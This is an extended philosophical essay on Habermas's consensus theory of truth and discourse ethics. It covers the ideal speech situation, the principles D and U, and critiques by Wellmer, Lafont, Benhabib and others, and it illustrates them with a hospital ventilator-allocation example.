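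The German word *Verständigung* causes more trouble, because it can mean either understanding what people say or agreeing with them. B's sister may understand why the consultant wants to rank patients by their chance of survival and still reject the ranking. Habermas later separated the two meanings. In *Rationalitäts- und Sprachtheorie* (Habermas, 2009), he allowed that when a person announces what he intends to do, a hearer may recognize his reasons as good ones for him without sharing them. His theory of truth, however, requires actual agreement with the claim, for reasons that everybody shares.

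### Truth as ideal consensus

Habermas set out his consensus theory of truth in the Princeton lectures and in his 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"). In the lectures he wrote that the truth condition of a statement is "the potential assent of all others". These others include everyone a speaker could have talked to if her life had been as long as human history. According to the theory, a statement is true if and only if everyone who could take part in a discourse about it would agree to it, for good reasons, under ideal conditions of argument.

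Habermas wanted to replace the idea that a true statement corresponds to a fact. Following the English philosopher P. F. Strawson, he denied that facts are things in the world. Somebody can move or break the clock at the desk, but the fact that it ran an hour fast has no location, and people can only state it. People who want to check the statement therefore end up comparing it with other statements, such as a technician's report. They can also look at the clock, but in his view what they see settles a dispute only when somebody offers it as a reason, which others can then question.

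Habermas counted only a rational consensus, which people reach through what he called the "unforced force of the better argument". The committee's agreement would not count if its members agreed because they were tired, nor would B's sister's if she gave in to a threat. He could not ask competent judges to say which consensus is rational, because people would first have to agree on who is competent, and somebody could then ask whether that agreement was rational. He tried to stop this regress by judging a consensus by the form of the discussion that led to it. If the discussion had the right form, people could have been moved only by the arguments, and their agreement would be rational whatever it was about.

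### The ideal speech situation

He called a discussion of this form an ideal speech situation. "Wahrheitstheorien" gives it four conditions, all of which concern equal chances.

Everybody must have the same chance to open a discussion and to keep it going with questions and answers, so nobody may be excluded. The committee violates this rule if it meets before B's sister can get to the hospital, or if the chairman ends the meeting as soon as his own side is ahead.

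Participants must have the same chance to put forward claims, explanations and objections, so that no assumption stays beyond criticism. A discussion breaks this rule if only consultants may question the survival scores, because the sister could then attend but not contest the number that decides the case.

Participants must also have the same chance to express their attitudes, feelings and wishes. Habermas wanted this to exclude deceit and self-deception, because a discussion can be misleading if people hide their motives from the others or from themselves. A doctor might defend the queue as the fairest rule, perhaps without realizing that he likes it because he never has to tell a family he chose someone else.

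Finally, participants need the same chance to give orders and to refuse them, to make promises, and to demand that others account for what they do. This rules out threats, even unspoken ones. Even if a nurse has as many turns to speak as the consultant in a debate about ventilators, she has a reason to agree with him that is unrelated to his arguments if he will decide next month whether to renew her contract.

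Self-deception is especially hard to detect because the people involved don't know that anything is wrong. Habermas studied it in a 1974 essay on disturbed communication, using families as his main case. Relatives who cannot risk an open conflict may interrupt each other, or restate a disagreement as if it were an agreement, and so preserve a "pseudo-consensus". Similarly, the members of a hospital committee might all agree that every patient matters while holding opposite views about who should be treated first.

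### Alexy's rules

In 1978 the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy formulated similar requirements as rules for speakers. Habermas adopted some of these rules in 1983, paraphrased here with the distortion each one excludes.

| Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| No speaker may contradict himself. | Arguing both sides as it suits him |
| A speaker who applies a term to one thing must be ready to apply it to everything relevantly similar. | Special pleading |
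| Different speakers may not use the same expression with different meanings. | Sham agreement |
| Speakers may assert only what they really believe. | Deceit |
| Anyone who disputes a claim that is not under discussion must give a reason for doing so. | Stalling |
| Everyone who can speak and act may take part. | Exclusion |
| Everyone may question any assertion. | Unequal speaking rights, protected dogmas |
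| Everyone may introduce any assertion. | Unequal speaking rights, control of the agenda |
| Everyone may express their attitudes, wishes and needs. | Suppression of needs, which can hide self-deception |
| No coercion inside or outside the discussion may keep speakers from using these rights. | Threat |

None of these rules directly forbids self-deception. The doctor who likes the queue because it spares him painful conversations sincerely believes it is fair, so he obeys the rule against deceit. The right to express needs and to question any assertion allows his colleagues to raise the matter, but they may not think to do so.

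Habermas meant these rules as part of the standard for judging a debate's result, not as a procedure for running a meeting. A real committee has to limit speaking time, because a discussion in which anyone may question any assertion could go on indefinitely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a neutral observer can check whether people followed an institution's rules, but the participants have to judge for themselves whether they tested the arguments severely enough.

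He argued that people who take part in an argument presuppose such rules. He thought it makes no sense to say "Using lies, I finally convinced him", because a person who uses lies has only talked the other into something. German marks this distinction more firmly than English, in which people do say that a lie convinced somebody. His point works better in the first person. If B's sister finds out that she accepted the arrival times only because the nurse lied about them, she can no longer treat the nurse's word as a good reason.

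### Justified but false

If the physicists of 1850 had met all these conditions, they would still have agreed that Newton's law of gravitation was true, because they had excellent evidence for it. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the law predicted, and in 1915 Einstein explained the difference with a new theory of gravity. The earlier physicists would therefore have been wrong even if no one had been deceived or excluded from the discussion.

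The ideal speech situation regulates how people treat each other but leaves open how much they know. Let C(*p*, *s*) mean that people with the information *s* would agree on the claim *p* after arguing under ideal conditions. People may stop agreeing as they learn more, just as a claim can lose its warrant. If it were enough for truth that ∃*s* C(*p*, *s*), Newton's law and its negation could both be true. To avoid this, Habermas would have to require an agreement that lasts however *s* grows into a larger state *t*:

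∃*s* ∀*t* (*t* ≥ *s* → C(*p*, *t*))

This is Wright's formula for superassertibility, with agreement in place of warrant. A defender of the consensus theory has to explain what the agreement adds.

Albrecht Wellmer, a philosopher who had once been Habermas's assistant, argued in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986) that a consensus is rational only because the people in it have good reasons, and that their agreement is not a further reason. A physicist explaining why she accepts Newton's law of gravitation will talk about the orbits of the planets. Her colleagues' agreement may be useful evidence for somebody who cannot do the calculations, but only because it suggests that they have good reasons.

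"Wahrheitstheorien" already contained a partial answer. Habermas wrote there that truth means people could reach a well-founded consensus at any time and place if they entered into discourse, not that they have actually reached one. He also required that they be free to revise the concepts in which they had framed the question, as Einstein revised the concepts of space and time. But this answer depends on what makes a consensus well-founded, and being free to revise concepts does not give people the observations they lack.

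Habermas could say that the potential participants always included Einstein and everyone else who will ever have something to add. His theory would then be close to Peirce's and have the same trouble with lost facts, such as the number of cakes on the tray.

Another problem is that nobody can tell whether a real discussion has met the ideal. The committee can count speaking turns, but it cannot list everyone who would have had something relevant to say. If its members held a second meeting to decide whether the first was free of distortion, they could have the same doubts about the second. Checking whether everyone who could ever have spoken would agree is no easier than checking whether a claim matches reality, which is the correspondence theorist's standard for truth.

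Habermas conceded that people can never confirm that they have met the conditions. He came to regret the phrase "ideal speech situation" because it suggested a perfect state that real discussions should approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later described the conditions as assumptions that participants must make to treat their discussion as a serious test.

Participants can find out that one of these assumptions is false. If the committee learns that nobody told B's sister about the meeting, it has a reason to reopen the question. If it looks hard for such faults and finds none, it may treat its result as reasonable for now. Habermas called the assumptions "standards for a self-correcting learning process". They sensibly explain when people may rely on a result and when they should reconsider it, but this is an account of justification rather than truth. In her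 introduction to Habermas, Fultner draws the same conclusion about the consensus theory as a whole.

### The revision of 1999

Habermas came to agree, and he explained his change of mind in a 1996 essay on Rorty, which he included in *Truth and Justification* (1999). He never allowed "Wahrheitstheorien" to appear in English, but he reprinted it in the German collection of 2009, directly before the Rorty essay.

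Habermas rejected Rorty's conclusion that truth is not a goal of inquiry. He accepted that nobody can step outside language to compare a belief with bare reality, but he thought Rorty had overlooked what people do when they are not arguing. Nobody would cross a bridge or have an operation if they regarded the knowledge behind it as just the hypothesis that had met the fewest objections so far. People take such knowledge to be true and act on it. If the bridge begins to sway, they doubt the engineers' calculations and have to argue about them. Once they have answered every objection they can find, they have no more reason to stay off the bridge.

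Habermas wrote that people "cannot avoid being realists" when they act, because they all have to cope with the same world. *Kantian Pragmatism and the Habermasian Anti-Deflationist Account of Truth* (Ueda, 2020) quotes this passage and the next, where Habermas applies the point to argument. He wrote that people who assume there is one world for everyone can see that "we can err even in the case of well-justified belief", and he concluded that truth "transcends justification".

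On the revised view, a factual statement is true because of how things are in the world, whether or not anyone would agree to it. Even after the best possible discussion, the committee could be wrong about whether the clock at the desk ran fast. If there were eleven cakes on the tray, the statement that there were eleven is true even if no inquiry could now establish the number. Habermas had also given up any view, such as Putnam's, that equates truth with ideal assertibility.

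He did not return to the correspondence theory. The objective world, as he now described it, consists of objects and events but not of facts, because people can state facts only in a language of their own making, so he still needed discourse. When a bridge sways, the engineers know that something is wrong, but they have to weigh reasons to find out what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they would also have to carry out tests, since scientists combine argument with experiment. But somebody has to interpret the results and defend the interpretation, so discourse remains the only way to settle whether a disputed statement deserves belief. Discourse can still lead to false beliefs, and in the introduction to the 2009 collection Habermas calls beliefs rational if there are good reasons for them, whether or not they are true.

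Practical success cannot guarantee truth either. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges that stand up, although Einstein showed that the theory is not exactly right.

Readers disagree about how much of his consensus theory Habermas gave up. Apel, who had defended a similar theory, accused him of abandoning the discourse theory of truth altogether. Ueda believes that Habermas kept a consensus theory but replaced ideal agreement with actual agreement. On this reading, a statement is true only if the participants in a discourse actually agree that it is justified, and their agreement reliably captures the objective world. That is hard to reconcile with Habermas's claim that truth goes beyond justification. If truth required actual agreement, the statement that the clock ran fast would not have been true until people had discussed it.

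Wellmer found a difficulty in the new theory too. If the "objective world" is the world that natural science describes, Habermas has no account of truth about history and culture. If it includes history and culture, calling it "objective" means little more than that truth does not depend on context. Ueda replies that Wellmer confuses truth with the rightness of norms. This answers the objection for norms, but not for facts about institutions. It is a fact that the Spanish Ministry of Health endorsed first come, first served, but natural science does not describe ministries.

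Habermas made this change only for factual truth. He still defined the rightness of moral norms by idealized agreement, because he thought no realm of objects makes norms right in the way the clock makes a statement about it true.

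## Why discourse ethics keeps agreement as the standard for moral norms

Habermas and Apel called their theory of moral norms discourse ethics. To defend it, Habermas had to explain what people must be able to accept, and why their agreement should make a norm right even though it cannot make a factual statement true.

### The principles D and U

Habermas stated the theory in two principles, the discourse principle (D) and the principle of universalization (U). He reworded both several times, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on him records. In substance, this is D as he put it in 1983 and U as he put it in 1996:

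- D: A norm can claim to be valid only if all those affected approve of it, or could approve of it, as participants in a practical discourse.
- U: A norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each individual's interests and value-orientations.

A practical discourse is an argument about what people should do, under the rules Habermas adopted from Alexy. Value-orientations are people's ideas of what matters in life. The discourse principle (D) leaves open what people must consider before they approve of a norm, whereas the universalization principle (U) requires them to consider what would happen to each person if everybody followed it.

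In 1983 Habermas argued for U and inferred D from it. By 1992 he had reversed the order and widened D to cover every kind of rule for action, including laws, so that only U was specific to morality. He also dropped U's 1983 requirement that people prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives.

That clause matters when two rules compete. Let A(*i*, *n*) mean that person *i*, after full argument, freely accepts the consequences of everyone's following the norm *n*. Taken literally, the later version of U amounts to:

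V(*n*) ↔ ◇∀*i* A(*i*, *n*)

This means a norm is valid if there could be a discussion in which everybody accepts it. Because of the word "jointly", a single discussion must be able to persuade them all; it isn't enough that each person could accept the norm in some discussion or other (∀*i* ◇A(*i*, *n*)). But two rival norms could still both pass, each in a different discussion. The 1983 clause prevented this, because people cannot prefer each of two norms to the other. Without that clause, Habermas can pick out one norm only by making the stronger claim that everyone *would* accept that norm in particular.

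U is Habermas's replacement for Kant's categorical imperative, which says that a person should act only on principles she could will everyone to follow. A person can apply Kant's test alone. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) argues that Kant could trust people to do this only because he tacitly assumed they could imagine themselves in everyone else's situation. A consultant who has never been seriously ill may believe that anyone would accept ranking patients by chance of survival. He might learn that he is wrong if he had to propose the ranking to a woman whose doctors have told her for years that her prospects are poor.

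### Two rules for one ventilator

Suppose the hospital has to choose between giving an available ventilator to patient A, who arrived first, and giving it to patient B, who is more likely to leave intensive care alive. U concerns the general observance of a rule, so people have to judge what would happen if hospitals always gave ventilators to whoever arrived first, or always to the patient with the best chance. Either rule would affect many more people than A and B.

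| Who is affected | Objection to first come, first served | Objection to best chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | None tonight | He dies although a ventilator was free when he came in |
| Patient B | She dies so that the hospital can treat a man who will probably die anyway | None tonight |
| People who live far away or have no car | They usually arrive after others | The delay may make them sicker and lower their scores |
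| People with a lasting illness that lowers their scores | They may need longer to get there | They could come last every time |
| Anyone who may need a ventilator later | Fewer of them will survive | If hospitals reassign ventilators, they could lose theirs to a stronger patient |
| Doctors and nurses | They have to let patients die whom they could have saved | They have to rank patients and explain the ranking to families |

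Any rule for allocating ventilators, including a lottery, will leave somebody without one. If wanting to live were enough to veto a rule, no rule could pass. The universalization principle (U) is therefore workable only if people have to give reasons that others can also recognize as reasons. Patient A's wish to live doesn't favour the queue over other rules, because B has the same wish. People who live far away can give such a reason against the queue, because it could let a bus timetable decide who lives and who dies, and anyone can see that this is a poor basis for the decision.

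Such objections can lead people to revise a rule. People with a chronic illness might find the survival ranking easier to accept if it counted only a patient's chance of surviving intensive care, not how long the patient was likely to live afterwards. Close cases could also be settled by lottery, as New York's guidelines did for ties among adults.

But some patients would still come last every time and would have to accept a higher risk of death so that more of the others could live. Rawls would have people choose principles of justice without knowing their own state of health, and they might then all gamble on the rule that saves the most lives. Under U they know who they are, so a man with a lasting lung disease could understand the argument for that rule and still think it puts too much risk on him. U leaves the people in the discussion to judge whether his refusal is reasonable. The committee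 can therefore use U to decide whom to hear and what to discuss, but U won't settle what it should conclude.

### Apel's argument from performative contradiction

A utilitarian, who thinks the right rule is the one with the best overall consequences, could reject U and hold that the survival ranking is right even if the man with the lung disease can never accept it. Apel tried to show that nobody can consistently reject the basis of discourse ethics. In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990), he claimed he could justify its basic form beyond dispute, without relying on a forecast of history or a picture of a better world.

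His argument uses performative contradiction, which *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines as a conflict between what a speaker claims and something she has to presuppose for her act to count as a valid claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining but I don't believe it". Both halves could be true, but a person who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it.

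Suppose a sceptic tells the hospital's committee, "Nobody ever has to answer anyone else's objections." If he only wants to annoy them, he does not contradict himself. But if he presents it as a claim they should accept for good reasons, he has to let them test those reasons, and so he relies on the rule he denies. Apel thought the same would happen to anyone who argued against the equal right to speak or the ban on coercion. He concluded that these rules have an ultimate justification, since people cannot dispute them without contradicting themselves or prove them without already using them.

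The sceptic could refuse to argue. Habermas replied that a person can leave a particular argument, but cannot permanently give up a way of life in which people ask each other for reasons, except through suicide or severe mental illness. This makes it likely that the sceptic will argue sometimes, but it does not show that he must argue with B's sister about the ventilator.

A more serious difficulty is that these rules only govern how people argue. The consultant could answer all the sister's objections honestly and at length, then decide without giving any weight to what happens to her brother or sister in the next bed. He would be behaving badly, but he would not have contradicted anything he had to presuppose while arguing.

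Habermas accepted this criticism. He wrote that the equal right to speak and the requirement of truthfulness are "argumentative duties and rights", which hold within an argument and do not bind people morally outside it. He used performative contradictions to identify the rules of argument, and did not claim that they gave those rules an ultimate justification. Joseph Heath has pointed out that Habermas later denied that U itself could be justified in this way. Christoph Lumer reports that Habermas had attempted an argument like Apel's in the manuscript of his 1983 book and then removed it.

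### From the rules of argument to U

Habermas tried to derive the universalization principle (U) from the rules of argument and a modest idea of what it means to justify a norm. He imagined people who have lost a shared religion or way of life but still want to settle their conflicts by argument. They have no common idea of the good to appeal to and share only the practice of giving reasons.

1. Anyone who justifies a norm tries to convince the people concerned that there are good reasons to follow it.
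2. Anyone who argues seriously has to presuppose the rules of argument, which give everyone an equal say and forbid deceit and coercion.
3. Under these conditions, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can affect the result.
4. People can therefore justify a norm only if everyone could jointly accept its consequences for each person's interests and values.

Most critics object to the third step. The rules let B's sister raise any interest she likes, but they don't determine how much weight it should have. Suppose everyone in a devout town believes that God wants priests treated first. They discuss this openly and without fear, and they all agree. They have given everybody an equal hearing without giving everybody's interests equal weight. Habermas could answer that they would change their minds if they argued for longer, but the rules of argument don't guarantee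 that.

Habermas also had to answer the charge that his argument was circular. If the rules of argument already required people to treat each other as moral equals, he would have assumed what he wanted to prove. He replied that the rules have no moral content. Letting everyone into a discussion, for example, does not commit anybody to norms that bind everyone. This answers the charge, but it makes the third step harder to defend, because he then has to explain how a moral principle can follow from non-moral premises.

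Seyla Benhabib proposed stating the moral assumptions openly as premises. She thought D was enough without U, provided that people start from two moral principles, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. By these she meant that everyone capable of speech and action has a right to take part in moral argument, and that all participants have equal rights to raise topics and ask for reasons. This closes the gap, but a slaveholder who rejects universal respect no longer contradicts himself, so her argument works only for people who already share her starting point.

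William Rehg tried to complete Habermas's derivation by spelling out the two premises in more detail and adding an assumption, which he considered fairly harmless, about the circumstances in which people argue. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Rehg wrote with James Bohman, suggests that a successful derivation probably needs D, the presuppositions of argument, and an account of what a moral norm is. A moral norm binds people in general and so affects how each person can pursue their own interests. If everyone has to agree to it, as D requires, each person's interests become relevant.

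U does look like a natural conclusion from these premises, but D already assumes the main point in dispute. Utilitarians deny that a rule needs the agreement of everyone it affects. They can say so in a discussion without performative contradiction, while letting everyone speak, telling the truth and threatening nobody. Habermas calls D neutral because all societies argue and have no substitute for it. But people in all societies could use argument to discover which rule is best without thinking that their agreement makes it the best.

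In *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* (2000), Finlayson argues that the derivation of U is impossible. He thinks U is better understood as an inference to the best explanation, a hypothesis that people should accept because it makes the best sense of their moral practice. It would then need further premises from Habermas's theory of modernization, according to which societies come to rely on argument as religion and custom lose their authority. By the time of *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas presented U as a hypothesis and said that it needed such premises.

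That makes U easier to defend but less useful against a sceptic. U might correctly describe how people in modern societies settle moral disputes, but a person could still ask whether they ought to settle them that way. Habermas's theory of modernization also loses support. As Finlayson explains, the moral theory was meant to provide evidence for it, and cannot do so independently if it depends on that theory for its own support.

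The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Finlayson co-wrote, reports that nobody except perhaps Rehg thinks the derivation works. Discourse ethics could still be true. People believe many moral principles they can't derive from the rules of argument, and U may be attractive because it explains why a rule that only its beneficiaries could accept seems unjust. But Habermas did not succeed in showing, as he had hoped, that a sceptic is committed to U simply by arguing.

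### Why Habermas kept agreement for moral rightness

If people can agree for excellent reasons and still be wrong about the world, it seems they could be wrong about morality in the same way. A committee could choose the survival ranking after the best possible discussion, and the ranking could still be unjust.

Habermas denied that moral norms fail in the same way as factual beliefs. A bridge may sway whatever the engineers believe, but he thought that people discover a moral norm is bad through the protests of those who have to live under it. On his view, a norm that nobody could reasonably protest against cannot be wrong.

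Discourse ethics keeps agreement as the standard for moral norms because of a distinction Habermas draws between the objective world, which an observer can describe from outside, and the social world. The social world consists of relations that people regard as legitimate, such as those between doctors and patients, and is partly made up of people's beliefs and practices. According to Habermas, agreement reached through good argument only indicates that a factual statement is true, but it is part of what makes a norm valid.

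For Habermas, moral argument is partly discovery and partly construction. People cannot make a norm valid just by adopting it, because they can be mistaken about what they could all accept and they do not choose the conditions under which they have to argue. But they also make the rules they will have to obey, which is how he preserves Kant's idea of self-legislation.

On this view, calling a moral norm right means only that it would be acceptable under ideal conditions, which is close to how Habermas once understood truth. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this kind of rightness ideal warranted assertibility, as in the theory of truth that Putnam abandoned.

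The word "foreseeable" in U limits the test to consequences that people can foresee. A survival ranking might pass the test and later turn out to disadvantage people from poor districts, perhaps because the scores reflect years of bad medical care. Habermas followed the legal philosopher Klaus Günther in distinguishing two kinds of discussion. People first justify a norm for the cases they can anticipate, and when an unexpected case comes up, they discuss whether the norm is appropriate for it. This lets them correct their verdict, but it also makes a norm's validity depend partly on what people know. A believer in independent truth would say that the ranking had been unfair to those patients from the beginning.

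Habermas's reason for rejecting an independent moral truth is not very strong. He argues that moral statements could describe facts only if there were a moral order of the kind people once derived from God's creation or natural law, and he thinks philosophers can no longer defend such an order. But many modern realists defend moral facts without appealing to creation or natural law. Even if he is right that norms do not describe the objective world, showing that their rightness consists in agreement takes a further argument.

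### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont accepts most of Habermas's account of moral discussion but thinks it leads to a different conclusion. In *The Linguistic Turn in Hermeneutic Philosophy* (1999), she argues that people discussing a norm have to assume their question already has an answer. Habermas himself describes them as examining whether a practice is "in the equal interest of all". If the committee members agree that the survival ranking meets this description, they are agreeing on a claim about the ranking, and that claim could be false.

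Lafont argues that moral claims should be judged against the equal interest of everyone, as factual claims are judged against the objective world. On her account, a norm is right if it really is equally in everyone's interest, and agreement after fair discussion is the best available evidence that it is. She can therefore keep Habermas's rules for discussion but treat them as a test of rightness, not its definition. The objection is close to the older question of whether people would agree to a rule because it is just, or it is just because they would agree.

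Suppose a fair and careful committee underestimates how much people with chronic illnesses will suffer from knowing they always come last. Habermas can say that the discussion was not ideal because the committee lacked relevant information. Lafont can reply that the information was relevant because it concerned a real effect on those people's interests, and that this effect existed before anybody agreed about it.

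Habermas answered her in *Truth and Justification*. He denied that interests can be inspected the way a clock can. People interpret their needs in the light of their values, and they may revise those interpretations when they hear from others. Patient A might begin by wanting the ventilator for himself. After talking to a family from a distant village, he might no longer want to be saved by a rule that favours people with cars. People therefore work out together what is equally in everyone's interest, and nobody could establish it beforehand by adding up their interests from outside.

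This is a good description of how people learn what they want, but it only partly answers the objection. Patient A can reinterpret many of his interests, but he will still lose his life if he dies, however he understands it. An interest can also depend on a person's own outlook without depending on an agreement. Whether a man feels humiliated by coming last depends on how he sees his situation, but he would still feel humiliated if everyone agreed that he was not.

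Habermas has a better reply, which rests on the word "equal". Even if there are facts about how much A and B each stand to lose, there may be no prior fact about how to weigh A's place in the queue against B's greater chance of living. People would have to agree on a weighting together, and their agreement would settle what the facts could not. The reply depends on the assumption that they would agree. If they would not, Lafont can say that there is a right weighting that they failed to find, whereas Habermas would have to say that neither rule is right.

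### Questions about the good life

Habermas limits U to questions of justice, which concern what is equally good for everyone. He calls these questions "moral" and questions about how to live well "ethical". A ninety-year-old woman deciding whether she would want a ventilator faces an ethical question. The answer depends on her faith, her family and how she understands her life, and she can decide well without believing that everyone her age should make the same choice. Groups face ethical questions too, for instance when a religious order considers what kind of hospital to run.

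People can give reasons in ethical discussions, but Habermas does not expect those reasons to convince everybody. He made an exception for technologies that could alter human nature, such as genetic enhancement, which he thought raised ethical questions for the whole species. When ethical questions conflict with questions of justice, justice always takes priority. For example, a hospital could not turn away patients of another religion on the grounds that its founders valued a close community of believers.

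Charles Taylor and Martin Seel reject the priority of the right over the good and argue that people need some idea of the good before they can say what is right. Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy, Hilary Putnam and others doubt that Habermas can separate the two. The ventilator example supports their doubt. To decide whether a rule serves everybody's interests equally, people have to know whether the number of lives saved matters more than the number of years of life saved, and whether life on a machine is a benefit. Their answers will depend on what they think makes life good. Habermas's universalization principle (U) even mentions people's value-orientations. He conceded that there was a "remnant of the good at the core of the right", but he did not think that this threatened the distinction.

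Habermas's distinction between moral and ethical questions also makes his claim that moral questions have answers harder to test. He considered whether people might be unable to agree about abortion because their descriptions of it are inseparable from their religious and personal identities. If so, he suggested, they might have to treat it as an ethical question and look for a fair way to live with their disagreement. That may be sensible politics, but if philosophers call a question moral only when people could agree on the answer, they rule out by definition any moral question on which people would never agree.

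Feminist critics, drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan, objected to limiting morality to justice for another reason. A daughter at her father's bedside has responsibilities that do not come from any rule acceptable to everyone. Benhabib argued that the limit turns such experiences into a private matter and makes philosophers blind to "the concrete other". The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether this refutes Habermas, since participants in a moral discussion have to take up the perspectives of particular people. But they take up the daughter's perspective to judge a general rule, and that is only part of what she has to decide.

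### Agreement and compromise

Suppose that half the committee favours the queue and half favours the survival ranking. They compromise by using the queue on odd days and the ranking on even days. Nobody lies or makes a threat, and they all vote for the compromise. Even so, their agreement does not meet the standard set by U.

Habermas distinguishes an agreement (*Einverständnis*), which people accept because the same reasons convince them, from a contract (*Vereinbarung*), which each party accepts for reasons of its own. The committee has only made a contract. Each group, those who favour the queue and those who oppose it, accepts the alternation because its own side might otherwise lose every day of the month. None of them thinks that a patient's claim to a ventilator depends on the date. If one side gained two more votes, it would have good reason to reopen the question, even though no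 one had offered a new argument about patients.

Negotiation of this kind is strategic action, in which each side can keep its aims and consider only how much it has to give up. The result depends on what each side could do if the talks failed, so a settlement between a rich hospital and a poor one may be voluntary but unfair.

Habermas thought that many political conflicts involve particular interests that people cannot reconcile by argument, and that they should then seek a compromise by bargaining under fair conditions. Two districts that both want a new hospital may have no common reason to put it in either, and one could reasonably accept a road instead. But people still have to justify the conditions of the bargain by argument, such as whether the districts have equal power. In his theory, a compromise is legitimate only if the bargaining was fair by a standard that the parties could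 accept for shared reasons.

In practice it can be hard to tell an agreement from a compromise. Two committee members might vote for a lottery, one because she believes every patient has an equal claim and the other because he wants to avoid lawsuits. Habermas would call this a rational agreement only if both could endorse the lottery for the same reasons, and their votes do not show their reasons.

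### Those who cannot take part

A and B may both be unable to speak by the time the committee meets. Habermas treats U as a principle for real discussions with everyone affected, but some people cannot take part, and the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a comatose patient. The entry concludes that people can achieve at best a partial justification for many moral rules, meaning one that does not conclusively convince everyone but that nobody in a limited group of reasonable people has conclusively defeated.

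Habermas allows people to stand in for those who are absent, in what he calls an advocatory discourse. B's sister can say what B would have objected to, and committee members can try to imagine the views of next year's patients. This is unavoidable, since a general rule for ventilators will affect people nobody can yet name, including some not yet born. But if two doctors can imagine everyone else's objections, it isn't clear why one doctor couldn't do it alone, which is what Habermas had criticized Kant for allowing. A second doctor might notice something the first overlooked, which is a reason to consult her, but not to think that rightness consists in what the two of them agree on.

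Christopher McMahon finds a related problem with requiring a joint judgment by everyone affected. If a norm is not valid until all have judged it together, nobody has grounds for judging it valid before the others do. And once one person rejects the norm, it is no longer valid, so the others cannot tell him he is mistaken. Habermas can answer that the dissenter *would* agree under ideal conditions. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the actual discussion less important than Habermas wanted it to be.

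Infants, future people and animals raise different difficulties. An infant who needs a ventilator cannot object to a rule, but she may later be able to say whether she could have accepted it. Future people will also be able to speak, but only after the present generation has made its decisions. A dog could never take part in an argument about laboratory experiments. If D requires the possible agreement of participants in discourse, the dog's suffering matters only through what people would accept on its behalf.

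Habermas tried to include animals in discourse ethics by arguing that people interact with them and can harm them in ways that resemble the harms people do to each other. He concluded that people have duties to animals analogous to moral duties. This argument applies better to pets than to wild animals that die from pollution without ever interacting with people. It also bases the duties on something other than agreement, since people can harm a dog whether or not they would all accept a rule about it.

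Giving a dog an advocate does not restore agreement as the standard. An advocate for an adult in a coma can try to work out what he would have said, but an advocate for a dog can only ask what is good for it. Everyone in the discussion might agree with her answer and still be wrong.

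## The case for a moral truth that no agreement makes

Everyone could agree about what is good for a dog and be wrong. Many moral realists think the same can happen on any moral question, including questions about people who can speak for themselves.

These realists believe in what philosophers call stance-independent moral facts. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, defines a stance-independent fact roughly as one whose full explanation mentions nobody's attitudes or activities, "whether actual or counterfactual". This rules out explaining a moral fact by what people accept or by what they would accept under ideal conditions. The American philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that basic moral principles are as much a part of reality as those of mathematics, and that no ideal observer or hypothetical consensus makes them true.

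"Realism" also has a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines a realist as anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Someone who defines moral truth by ideal agreement could accept both points, and would then disagree with Shafer-Landau only about what makes the claims true.

### Arguing as though there were an answer

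Realists usually begin with how people talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise looks like the same sort of claim as the claim that Nyx is a black cat. If two people argue about Nigel's promise, each treats the other's claim as false. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Moral Realism*, many philosophers regard realism as the default position because it seems to make the best sense of moral error, moral progress, and disagreement among sincere, well-informed people.

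This doesn't prove much by itself. Two friends can disagree about where to have dinner without either believing anything false, and some philosophers think moral disputes are conflicts of attitude like this one.

David Enoch, an Israeli philosopher, defends moral realism by considering how people ought to handle conflicts. If one friend wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film, they should take turns or toss a coin, because each has only a preference. But if two doctors disagree about whether a patient can breathe without a ventilator, they should examine him, and the one with better evidence shouldn't offer to toss a coin. If a colleague proposes disconnecting a disabled patient because his care is expensive, a doctor who objects doesn't owe a compromise, and would be wrong to offer to disconnect every second patient. Enoch concludes that she is not merely expressing a preference.

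The argument works well against the view that moral claims express preferences. It is less effective against Habermas, who also distinguishes moral agreement from compromise and thinks a claim to rightness holds for everyone. He can say that the doctor should stand firm because the disabled patient could never accept the proposal.

Enoch's other main argument is about deliberation. A doctor deciding whether to disconnect a patient from life support tries to find the right answer, and doesn't think that her choice will be right just because she made it. Physicists believe in electrons because they can't explain their observations without them. Enoch thinks people are likewise justified in believing in normative truths because they can't deliberate without them, and nobody can avoid deliberating. If he is right, Harman's point that moral facts don't explain our observations is not a decisive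 objection, because explaining observations is only one way to justify a belief.

An obvious reply is that needing something does not make it exist. On Price's account of truth as a "convenient friction", people may have to argue as if there were an answer even when there isn't one. Enoch responds that the same doubt applies to science, since our need to explain the world doesn't guarantee that it has an explanation. That makes the two cases more alike, but successful predictions also support belief in electrons, and deliberation provides no comparable support for belief in moral truths.

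The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued for realism about reasons in general. He asked readers to imagine a man who doesn't care about agony he will suffer in the future. Parfit thought the man still has a strong reason to avoid it, whatever he now wants. The reason would remain even if everyone else agreed with the man that his agony didn't matter. This is hard to deny. Pain might be bad only because the person who feels it dislikes it. Its badness would then depend on an attitude, but still not on anybody's *judgment* about pain, which is what matters when people debate whether to cause it.

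### The lone dissenter

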